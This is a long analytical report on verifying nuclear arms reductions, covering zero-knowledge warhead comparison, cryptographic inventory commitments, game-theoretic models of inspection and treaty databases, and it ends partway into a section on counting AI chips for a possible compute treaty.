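| Genuine warhead, dummy's preload | 3,200 | 1,500 | 4,700 |

With one reference and one test item, the inspectors have a 50% chance of mismatching the detectors and exposing the dummy. The host's chance of going undetected through five such rounds is 1 in 32.

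Neutron counts also vary randomly from one exposure to the next. For an expected count of N, the typical variation is the square root of N, or about 71 for 5,000. A total of 5,300 differs from the expected count by more than four times that amount, so the inspectors would very probably notice it. They could easily miss a dummy that produced 5,050 unless they repeated the measurement.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host could preload exactly 3,500 counts every time, only the warhead's 1,500 counts would vary, typically by about 39. Inspectors who repeated the test often enough could measure this variation and work out the 1,500. The host therefore preloads the detectors with neutrons, whose number also varies. The total then typically varies by about 71, however the 5,000 counts are divided between the preload and the warhead.

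### Simulated warheads and metal cubes

Glaser and his colleagues first tested the protocol in computer simulations, using an agreed total of 5,000 and a test object containing tungsten rings. When they replaced the tungsten with lead, the flat pattern disappeared and the outline of the change became visible. They also simulated a subtler diversion by removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from part of one ring (Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). Yan and Glaser say the simulations of diverted material achieved "a high degree of discrimination".

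High-energy neutrons reveal an object's shape well but are less effective at distinguishing plutonium isotopes. The team therefore also simulated a beam of slower neutrons, which had too little energy to trigger the detectors directly. The detectors would mostly record the faster neutrons released when the beam split plutonium atoms. For a bare plutonium sphere 8 cm across, the simulation distinguished weapon plutonium with 93.7% plutonium-239 from material with 81.2%.

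*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a later physical demonstration at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. An arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes, hidden under an aluminium hood, stood in for the warhead. The seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel and can be counted. The detectors contain no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspectors could use for spying.

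The researchers preloaded the detectors, ran each test ten times and added up the bubbles in each detector. The agreed total for each was 1,191. They then calculated a score from the differences between the detectors' counts and this total. A genuine object should score about 7, because there are seven detectors.

| Arrangement of cubes | Score | Chance of a genuine object scoring this high |
|---|---|---|
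| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Negligible |
| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | Negligible |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last result is the least reassuring, because inspectors who rejected every item that scored 17.9 or more would wrongly reject about one in 77 genuine warheads, or 13 in a stock of 1,000. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small. They tested one angle and one neutron energy, and say further research with nuclear material is needed.

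They also calculated a host's chance of cheating undetected if it presented nine dummies alongside one genuine reference. If a mismatched dummy has a 10% chance of passing, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is 1/10 + (9/10 × 10%), or 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to under 4%.

Secrecy depends on the host following the protocol exactly. If its workers place a genuine warhead slightly to one side, the preload no longer cancels the image and the detectors record part of the design. Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host check the detectors in private before the inspectors read them. To stop the host from altering the counts, someone would first photograph the detectors and leave the film undeveloped. The inspectors could later compare the film with the detectors.

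Other researchers conceal the warhead's design by placing another object in the beam. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), neutrons pass through both the warhead and a mask whose composition the inspectors do not know. The inspectors repeat the measurement with the same mask and a second warhead, and compare the results. If the warhead lets through 30% of neutrons at some energy and the mask lets through 40%, the inspectors record 12%. They would also record 12% if the warhead let through 20% and the mask 60%. They can still infer that the warhead lets through at least 12%, whereas a flat reading would give them no such information.

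*Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* describes an MIT concept that also avoids forming an image with an array of detectors. The concept relies on how particular isotopes absorb and re-emit high-energy photons.

### Where the reference warhead comes from

These comparisons can show that two objects are alike, but not that either is a warhead. If the reference object is a dummy, identical dummies will pass every test.

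The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that inspectors choose. If 400 missiles carry the same type of warhead, the state would have to put dummies on 40 of them to have a 10% chance of supplying one, and those 40 missiles would be useless in a war. Inspectors could also choose warheads from three missiles and compare them. With 40 dummies deployed, the chance that all three were dummies would be about one in a thousand, and a mixture of dummies and real warheads would fail to match. Inspectors could then use attribute tests to check that the chosen warheads contained weapon plutonium.

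I think this is convincing for warheads on missiles that a state keeps ready to fire, and much less so for the rest.

If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as analysts believe China mostly does, inspectors have few or no warheads on missiles from which to choose a reference. Retired types and many tactical weapons are also in storage, and a warhead taken from a missile cannot serve as the reference for a different design.

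Warheads of the same design may also differ with age. Americium builds up in plutonium over time, and its gamma rays are nearly three times as strong after 20 years as after five, according to figures from Fetter and colleagues. Inspectors using a template based on those gamma rays could therefore reject a genuine warhead made in a different year. If they permitted a larger difference from the template to allow for this, a dummy could also pass more easily.

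Someone then has to guard the reference. The host will not let it leave the country, and the inspectors will not trust it if the host could have replaced it since their last visit. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the host use other warheads to prepare its preloads, because using the reference would make it harder to track. Seals, cameras and a jointly locked vault could help, but the inspectors would have to trust that equipment as well.

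The best time to choose a reference warhead is while the warheads are still on their missiles. When Washington and Moscow withdrew their tactical warheads in 1991 and 1992, they could have let inspectors select and seal a few of each type on the way to storage without delaying the withdrawal much. Inspectors authenticating the remaining warheads today would have to start with one chosen by the owner, or find other evidence of where a warhead had been.

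## Committing to a full inventory without disclosing it

The United States and Russia failed to exchange lists of their warheads even when relations were good. In September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share detailed information on their total stockpiles. In June 1995 the United States proposed a confidential exchange covering current totals and the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1980. Russia declined to discuss it, and showed no interest when the United States tried again in 2000.

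The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) recounts these attempts and describes a dilemma behind them. States will not share detailed lists until they trust each other, but they need the lists to build that trust. While they wait, they lose the chance to record and confirm which warheads each side is assembling and scrapping.

The study suggests that each side hand over a complete list at the start, in a form the other cannot read, and reveal selected entries later. It compares this to a sealed bid that the auctioneer cannot open without the bidder's help. The American physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar in 1990 for conventional forces in Europe, according to Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

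Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, turned the suggestion into a detailed scheme. They had in mind North Korea's objection that a list of its weapons would also serve as a list of targets.

### How a short number can bind a state to a document

The scheme relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short, fixed-length string called its hash. With SHA-256, an American standard, the hash is 256 bits long. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a serial number gives a completely different one. Anyone can compute a hash in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to the document, or to find two documents with the same hash.

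A hash alone would not keep a short record secret. Suppose a state hashes the sentence "Base 12 holds n warheads", where n is a whole number from 0 to 100. A rival who knows the format can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches. The state therefore adds a salt, a long string of random characters, before hashing. With a 256-bit salt, the rival would have to try about 10^77 possible salts for each version of the sentence.

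The hash of the salted record is a commitment. The state gives the hash to its rival and keeps the record and the salt to itself. To open the commitment, the state hands over the record and the salt, and the rival hashes them and compares the result with the hash it received earlier. If the two match, the state has not changed the record since it made the commitment.

### A hash tree for eight warheads

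The National Research Council suggested a separate hash for each warhead. Philippe and colleagues combine the hashes in a tree, so a state can commit to its whole list with one value.

Take a list of eight entries, each giving a warhead's serial number, type, location and status, together with its own salt. Let H stand for the hash function, and h1 to h8 for the hashes of the eight entries. The state hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

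- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6) and h78 = H(h7, h8)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

The state hands over only the root. Suppose inspectors later ask to see entry 6. The host gives them the entry and its salt, along with three further hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The inspectors then work their way up the tree:

1. They hash entry 6 and its salt to get h6.
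2. They combine h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. They combine h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. They combine h1234 and h5678 to get the root.

If their result equals the root they received at the start, entry 6 was on the original list in exactly this form. They learn nothing about the contents of the other seven entries from the three extra hashes.

Each additional level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold but adds only one hash to an opening. Twelve levels hold 4,096 entries and 13 hold 8,192, so a state with 5,000 warheads needs 13 levels and must supply 13 further hashes to open any one entry. If it filled the 3,192 unused places with blank entries, a rival would learn only that the list has room for 8,192 warheads.

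### From exchanging the roots to cutting weapons

Suppose two states each have 1,000 warheads, 20 at each of 50 sites, and agree to come down to 400. Each makes a tree with one entry per site, listing the warheads there. An exchange could go as follows:

1. On an agreed day, both sides stop moving warheads and hand over their root values.
2. Inspectors draw a number between 1 and 50, say 17, without knowing where site 17 is.
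3. The host halts traffic at the site and opens entry 17, which gives the location and the serial numbers of the 20 warheads.
4. The inspectors travel there and compare the warheads with the entry.
5. After visits to ten sites, each side scraps the 200 warheads it has shown. They then open ten more entries and repeat the process.

When the two states exchange root values, both lists are fixed, but nobody has checked them, so neither state has a baseline in the usual sense. The first cuts still start from a largely unchecked total, although a false entry can now be discovered later. If the treaty requires percentage cuts, each side can announce its total on the first day and keep the locations secret.

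If five of the 50 sites hold more warheads than their entries state, ten random visits have a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the five. By the time both sides are down to 400 warheads each, inspectors have visited 30 sites, and the chance is 99%. The 20 sites holding the retained warheads are still secret, though the two sides can agree to open some or all of them. In practice, each government would want to choose which types of warhead to give up, so it would have to swap some warheads between sites under observation.

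These percentages assume that the sites to visit are drawn at random. Philippe and colleagues recognise that North Korea might prefer to decide the order itself, starting with places the United States already knows about. A dishonest host that controlled the order could leave its five false entries until last, and inspectors would find nothing wrong in the first 45 visits.

If the agreement collapses after the first round, the rival knows the location of 10 sites instead of 50, and each side has given up 200 warheads instead of 600. Dividing each entry into two layers can limit the exposure further. In the design by Philippe and colleagues, the outer layer gives a site's coordinates, type and status, and contains a commitment to an inner layer. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium, and the host can keep it closed until inspectors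 are about to visit.

The outer layer also includes a random number that the inspectors supply shortly before the host prepares the entry. The host cannot prepare the entry without that number, so it cannot pass off an old commitment as a new one.

### Asking about a suspected site

A matching root proves that the state has not altered an entry since it committed to the list, but not that the list was complete. If a state with 1,000 warheads lists only 800, all 800 entries will open correctly, and inspectors may find every listed warhead in its place.

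The commitment makes some lies harder to maintain. The state has to decide what to leave out before it knows which sites the inspectors will draw or what its rival's spies will discover. Assad's government amended its chemical weapons declaration 17 times as inspectors asked about gaps. If it had committed to a full list in 2013, each added facility would have proved that the original list was incomplete.

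Inspectors also need a way to ask about a particular place without seeing the rest of the list. With a simple list of sites, a state could enter the same place twice with different contents and reveal whichever entry suited it. Philippe and colleagues prevent this by giving every place exactly one entry. They lay a grid over North Korea with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points and a tree of 18 levels. They expect 100 to 200 points to hold sites that North Korea would have to declare. The entries for all the other points commit it to having no such sites there.

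If American analysts suspect a building, they give North Korea its coordinates, and North Korea opens the matching entry. If the entry lists a site, both sides can wait for a scheduled inspection to check its contents. If the entry is blank, North Korea has to let inspectors in to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

The United States could not easily use such questions to map the whole programme. If there were 150 listed sites, ten questions about random points would have only a 1% chance of finding one. For the same reason, the United States would seldom find an unlisted site this way unless satellites or informants had already suggested where to look.

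### Tagging the declared warheads

Inspectors can also detect hidden warheads that appear among declared ones, provided they can tell the two apart. A serial number may not be enough, since a state could stamp a listed warhead's number on a hidden one and show inspectors whichever was closer. Inspectors can therefore attach a tag to each warhead or its container when they first visit a site.

A tag is a feature that identifies one object and is hard to copy or move to another. The National Research Council's examples include a film of randomly scattered reflective particles and the microscopic surface of the weld between a container and its lid. Inspectors would combine the tag with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the container. The two sides could guard against forged tags and hidden listening devices by designing the tags together and taking randomly chosen ones apart in a laboratory.

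In Fetter's proposal, inspectors tag every declared warhead, so an untagged one found later is evidence of a violation. If ten of the 100 warheads at a maintenance plant are untagged, inspectors who examine 20 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. A cheating state would therefore have to keep its hidden warheads away from declared bases and plants, where it would normally service them and mount them on missiles.

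Tags cannot reveal a warhead that never leaves an undeclared bunker, where a small crew could maintain it for years. The scheme therefore guards better against a hidden force that a state wants to train with, move and deploy than against a small reserve in storage.

### If the host stops, or the mathematics fails

A host can refuse to open an entry, and its rival cannot read the entry without the host's help. North Korea could have committed to a full list in 1992 and still turned inspectors away from its two suspected waste sites. The rival can protect itself only by cutting its arsenal in step with the disclosures, so that if the host refuses in the second round, the rival loses only the 200 warheads it scrapped in the first. The rival may also struggle to tell bad faith from an accident, because a government that loses its salts in a fire or a coup cannot open its entries even if it wants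 to.

Hash functions can also become less secure over time. In 2005 the National Research Council used SHA-1, an American standard, as its example of a hash function. It said experts had noted no deficiency in SHA-1, but that a longer hash would give an extra margin of safety. Researchers have since produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A state that could do this when it made its commitment could prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash and choose later which one to reveal.

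A state would find it much harder to replace an entry it had committed to honestly, because it would need a second document that matches an existing hash. For a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search would take about 2^256 attempts, compared with 2^128 to find any matching pair. The two sides can also each choose a hash function they trust and join the results, so that a cheat would have to find two documents that match under both functions. If one function came under suspicion, the parties could make new commitments with a stronger one.

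A failure of secrecy would be worse, because a rival might then learn where the warheads were. A hash is safer in this respect than an encrypted list, which a rival could store for decades and read if codebreakers eventually defeated the encryption or a spy stole the keys. A hash is too short to contain the list. In the National Research Council's example, the salt has 1,024 bits and the hash 160, so about 2^864 different salts would make any given warhead record fit the same hash, and even unlimited computing power could not pick out the true record. However, a spy who stole the records themselves could use the hash to confirm that they were genuine.

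### Trials with invented warheads

A single list goes out of date as warheads move between bases and repair plants. Philippe and colleagues suggest making new commitments at regular intervals, each including a hash of the one before, so that a state cannot later alter earlier ones. A team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies developed a more detailed version that tracks individual warheads.

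Perry and Zhukov, who worked on the project, call each warhead's record a passport. Whenever a warhead moves, undergoes maintenance or goes to be dismantled, its owner sends the other side a new commitment linked to the warhead's previous one. The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty's rules, which might, for example, allow dismantlement only at certain plants. This proof is a piece of computer code rather than a neutron measurement. The other side can check it without learning which warhead has moved, and can later ask to see chosen details.

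In one example, Russia sends a warhead by train on a journey required to take 72 to 80 hours, and a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it must mark the entry as an exception and explain the delay. American officials then accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

The prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof and less than 0.025 seconds to check it. At 10,000 updates a day, the rate Perry and Zhukov use to estimate storage needs, a state would need about 260 computers like the one in their tests, which would be a small expense for a nuclear-armed state.

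Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) say in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* that the team demonstrated the approach in December 2022, while Perry and Zhukov say that the team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The warhead records were invented. The team modelled the Russian side on what American specialists had learned while helping to secure Russian storage sites between 1995 and 2013. The State Department and the governments of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden helped to pay for the work.

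The system would take its data from the databases that each military already uses to manage its warheads. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have good reason to keep these accurate, since an error could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. This is good evidence that each government knows what it has, but not that it would give every warhead a passport. A warhead left out from the start would generate no updates and therefore no failed proofs.

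Pomper and colleagues deal with this partly by adding physical checks, including sensors on the vehicles and equipment that handle warheads and inspections of suspect sites. They examine two ways to cheat: making undeclared warheads, and running undeclared warheads through the monitored system. The physical checks would bring back some of the intrusion that cryptography was meant to avoid. In a foreword, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warns that the US Air Force and Navy would have to accept whatever the United States demanded of Russia.

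NTI's *Innovating Verification* describes a project on how to check baseline declarations without exposing sensitive information. Officials from the American defence, energy and state departments took part, along with officials from Norway, Sweden and Britain. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a three-day workshop in which 25 people from countries with and without nuclear weapons simulated a negotiation on verifying warheads.

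A government could commit to an inventory before real negotiations begin. Philippe and colleagues imagine North Korean diplomats bringing a root value on a piece of paper to the first meeting, which would commit them to a list of weapons without revealing the weapons' locations to the Americans.

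## What comparisons across agreements show about waiting for verification

A state that hands over a sealed inventory is trying to reassure its rival without giving it a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the conflict between these two aims, which they call the transparency–security trade-off, accounts for a substantial share of failures to control arms. Each side has to see enough of the other's arming to deter cheating, but what its inspectors see may also help it attack. States can agree only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating without endangering the state being inspected.

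### When inspection is both sufficient and safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret. Its rival can offer it a better settlement of their disputes in return for restraint, or can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. In each period, which I will call a year, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Both states value a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now. The first state will comply if:

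δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding conflict, W is what the state can get once armed, and V is what it gets if its rival punishes it. The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to the two states together. If they fight or race now, the rival gets 6, the state that might arm gets 3, and 1 is lost. Once armed, that state could insist on 7. With k = 0.1, λ = 20% and δ = 0.9, the temptation to arm is 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.62, and the state will resist it only if the rival has at least a 61% chance of detecting an attempt. If the rival's satellites and spies give it only a 30% chance, the rival also needs inspectors.

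Inspection adds a second condition. The rival must prefer the agreement to attacking with what its inspectors have learned, and the inspected state must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. With these numbers, expelling them and arming is worth 3.32 to the inspected state. If a conflict would be worth M to the better-informed rival, the condition is 1 + 0.9M + 3.32 ≤ 10, so M can be at most 6.31.

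The table assumes that each extra 10 percentage points of detection shifts some of the value of a conflict to the rival.

| Shift per 10 points | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 66% | 92% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 71% | 61% | No |

Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspectors reveal nothing useful for a conflict. Even then, detection never has to be certain, because a state that gains from the agreement would risk losing those gains by cheating. This strengthens the case for using information barriers and for accepting less than complete proof.

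Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm. But their model concerns new weapons, and everyone learns immediately when a state has acquired them. It therefore leaves out the main danger for a baseline, which is a stock hidden before the treaty and kept hidden for years. The model is more useful for explaining why a state might refuse inspectors than for determining how complete a declaration must be before cuts begin.

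### Warships, Iraq and the INF Treaty

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three groups of negotiations. They say the arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which could draw on conscripts and civilian aircraft factories.

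Inspection might have made those wider limits possible, but Britain feared that inspectors would expose its shortages. Its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and one minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

In Iraq, the office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had no weapons left to hide, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

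The Cold War cases also fit this pattern. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but SALT succeeded once satellites could count launchers. The first INF negotiations failed, but the second succeeded after negotiators replaced "anytime anywhere" inspections with narrower ones.

There is good evidence that leaders worried about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it decided every outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and they judge the danger of inspection largely by what the participants believed. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders decided that their military was mainly hiding its own incompetence. So the danger had become "mild" partly because the leaders had changed their minds, which the model does not predict.

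The Iraq case also relies on the doubtful claim that enough inspectors could have satisfied Washington. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group's work, but that group never fully documented the destruction of Iraq's biological agents.

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives more weight to domestic politics. According to the New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

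### What a database of treaties can show

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. In April 2026, about 60 people working in teams spent two days analysing it. Their results are useful as rough counts, but the teams sometimes applied different definitions to the same data.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements by their strongest form of oversight:

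- verified compliance, in which someone else checks what a state reports
- demonstrated compliance, in which states report on themselves
- consultation, in which states can only raise concerns
- no oversight

Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The team describes verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but its examples include SALT, which provided for no inspectors, and the INF Treaty, whose parties inspected each other. Fewer treaties must therefore have had on-site inspection than the team calls verified.

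Another part of the database lists 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) places them in 31 agreements, while *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) places them in 33. On either count, about a quarter of the 128 agreements have a verification mechanism.

States did the checking themselves in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties. International bodies did it in nearly half of the mechanisms in treaties with more parties. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies tended to have access to wider areas and states inspecting each other to examine individual items more closely. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms.

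These percentages count mechanisms, so a treaty with ten kinds of inspection has ten times the weight of a treaty with one. Sixty-one of the 99 mechanisms come from two-party treaties, so the sample is a poor guide to what a larger group of states would accept.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure how intrusive verification was in 31 agreements. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six features:

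- the number of mechanisms
- the depth of access
- whether inspections start automatically
- how much of a weapon's life they cover
- the independence of the inspectors
- provisions on national technical means

The team gave the first two features the most weight. START I scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights, scored 36.47. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on a verification protocol, still scored 18.82.

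Treaties on weapons that the team considered high-risk scored 13.97 points more on average than the others, which is some evidence that states demand more inspection for more dangerous weapons. But the team chose the weights, and users of its online tool can change the rankings by choosing different ones. The team attributes exceptions to this pattern to politics, and thinks the American–Russian treaties scored highest because both sides had the incentive and the power to demand inspection.

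The database has less information on when inspection has to start. Its coders label the purpose of each mechanism as initial, updated, challenged or completed. An "initial" label indicates an early check, but not whether states had to finish that check before reducing their forces. The treaty on conventional forces and the INF Treaty both had baseline inspections, but both allowed reductions before the inspections were finished. To find out how often verification came first, researchers would have to code the earliest lawful date for reductions and whether a failed check could stop them.

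Failed negotiations are a more serious gap because they leave no treaty to code. Suppose governments insist on inspection in 100 negotiations, of which 20 succeed, and do not insist in another 100, of which 40 succeed. The database would contain 60 treaties, a third of them with inspection, but it would not show that negotiations succeeded half as often when governments insisted. Even a record of all 200 negotiations would not prove that insisting on inspection caused the failures, since governments may insist mainly for weapons that are hard to limit anyway.

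Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* partly remedies this with a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, including the dates of any signature and entry into force. The dataset can include proposals that failed, but a researcher would still have to separate serious offers from those the superpowers made expecting a refusal.

### Why a better system can leave more doubt

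O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, showed that unambiguous evidence can be the wrong aim for verification, although Reagan administration officials wanted it in the 1980s. In his model, an inspected state knows how good the observer's system is when it decides whether to cheat. The observer, which does not know exactly how much the state would gain by cheating, then receives a signal of guilt or innocence and decides whether to accuse.

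O'Neill compared two systems:

| | Original | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a guilty signal if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a guilty signal if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it has cheated, given a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it has cheated, given an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |

The improved system makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, yet a guilty signal leaves the observer completely undecided about whether the state cheated. If the state still cheated 53% of the time, a guilty signal would make the observer about 90% sure that it had cheated. But the system deters most cheating, so a larger share of guilty signals are false alarms. The observer is still much better off, because it faces less cheating and can trust an innocent signal.

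O'Neill chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and a better system will often reduce doubt as well. With other numbers, he found that a better system could even raise cheating slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%, because the observer became more cautious about accusing. Both states still preferred the better system. Wittman derived a related paradox, that the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it.

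A common measure of verification leaves out false alarms. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown described an American scale on which "high confidence" meant at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill points out that a government could score 100% by accusing its rival whatever the evidence. Doing so would also destroy every treaty that the rival obeyed.

### Adequate and effective verification

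According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification good enough to allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. American officials came to call this "adequate" verification. Under this standard, a treaty could be acceptable even if violations too small to affect the military balance went undetected.

The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead. Its officials emphasized clear evidence more, and in 1985 the president told Congress that he would accept nothing less than strict compliance with every provision. The two standards differed less than this language suggested. When Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser, defined effective verification for the Senate in 1988, he too described detecting a militarily significant violation in time to keep the other side from benefiting from it.

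The difference between the two standards still matters for small violations. The State Department found that Russia might have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit in 2024. That finding could satisfy the older standard, but not a demand for proof of strict compliance.

Supporters of stricter verification reasonably worried about unequal secrecy. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, Moscow could learn a great deal from American newspapers and congressional hearings, and American politics would force Washington to keep its promises. The United States had no comparable way to watch the Soviet Union. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, even early detection may not lead to a timely response.

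### What waiting can cost

Waiting for a verified baseline is easiest to justify when a small hidden force could decide a war and the honest state would need years to rebuild. It prevents much less harm when both sides will keep large forces after the first cut.

Both sides keep arming while they wait for verification. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of world output. A treaty would save only part of that, but delaying it is certain to lose some of those savings, even if there turn out to be no hidden weapons.

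A demand for inspection can also be a pretext. One test is whether the government making the demand would accept the same inspectors at home. The United States failed this test when it retreated from its own first INF proposal. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the state may be hiding violations or may only fear spies. O'Neill warned that opponents of arms control could block worthwhile treaties by demanding verification that leaves no ambiguity, which no available system could provide for the agreements then under discussion.

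The chance to agree may not last. SIPRI observes that a technical problem, once solved, stays solved, while détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. If relations have a 15% chance of breaking down each year, negotiators who spend five years establishing a baseline have a 44% chance of still having a willing partner at the end. If they had cut first, the scrapped weapons would stay scrapped after a breakdown, but the honest state would have lost its best chance of finding out what its rival had kept.

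## Counting AI computing power before limiting it

No treaty limits how much computing power a state may use for artificial intelligence, but researchers have begun to draft such treaties. Most drafts would control compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. A baseline would be an agreed and checked list of the AI chips in each country, with their number, locations and owners.

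Some chips are much faster than others, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that works twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A treaty could cap a country's total, or it could cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. A cap on training is harder to verify, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

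### Chips compared with missiles

AI chips are in some ways easier to control than warheads. An H100 costs about $30,000, and developers need thousands of such chips at once to train a leading model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose accounting for chips instead of electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space.

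Few firms can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors tracking new AI chips would have only a handful of plants to watch, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk watched a single missile factory.

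The chips are harder to track once they leave the factory, because most go to private companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and many smaller owners held the rest. Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a list of owners would not show who was training models. The same data centre may run commercial products, scientific research and military programmes.

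The stock is also growing much faster than any missile force that inspectors have had to count. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that computing capacity was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, a list that was complete in January would cover only 62% of the world's computing capacity by July.

### What sales records show

A count could begin with the chip companies' records. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that most companies do not disclose exact sales, although Nvidia has revealed more than the others. Treaty inspectors could ask for the companies' records and should then be able to improve on outside estimates.

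Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The figures differ because Epoch assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation. A baseline would therefore have to state whether it includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents, to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the stock, unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster.

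Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At the upper end of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. Even if Beijing wanted to declare its compute honestly, companies that had bought smuggled chips would have good reason not to report them.

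China's own chip production adds another difficulty. UN inspectors in Iraq could compare the Scud missiles they found with the Soviet Union's export figures, and inspectors in China could likewise compare the Nvidia chips they found with Nvidia's sales figures. But Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. To count Huawei's chips, the United States would have to rely on Chinese records or on inspections of Chinese factories.

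### What satellites and electricity meters can find

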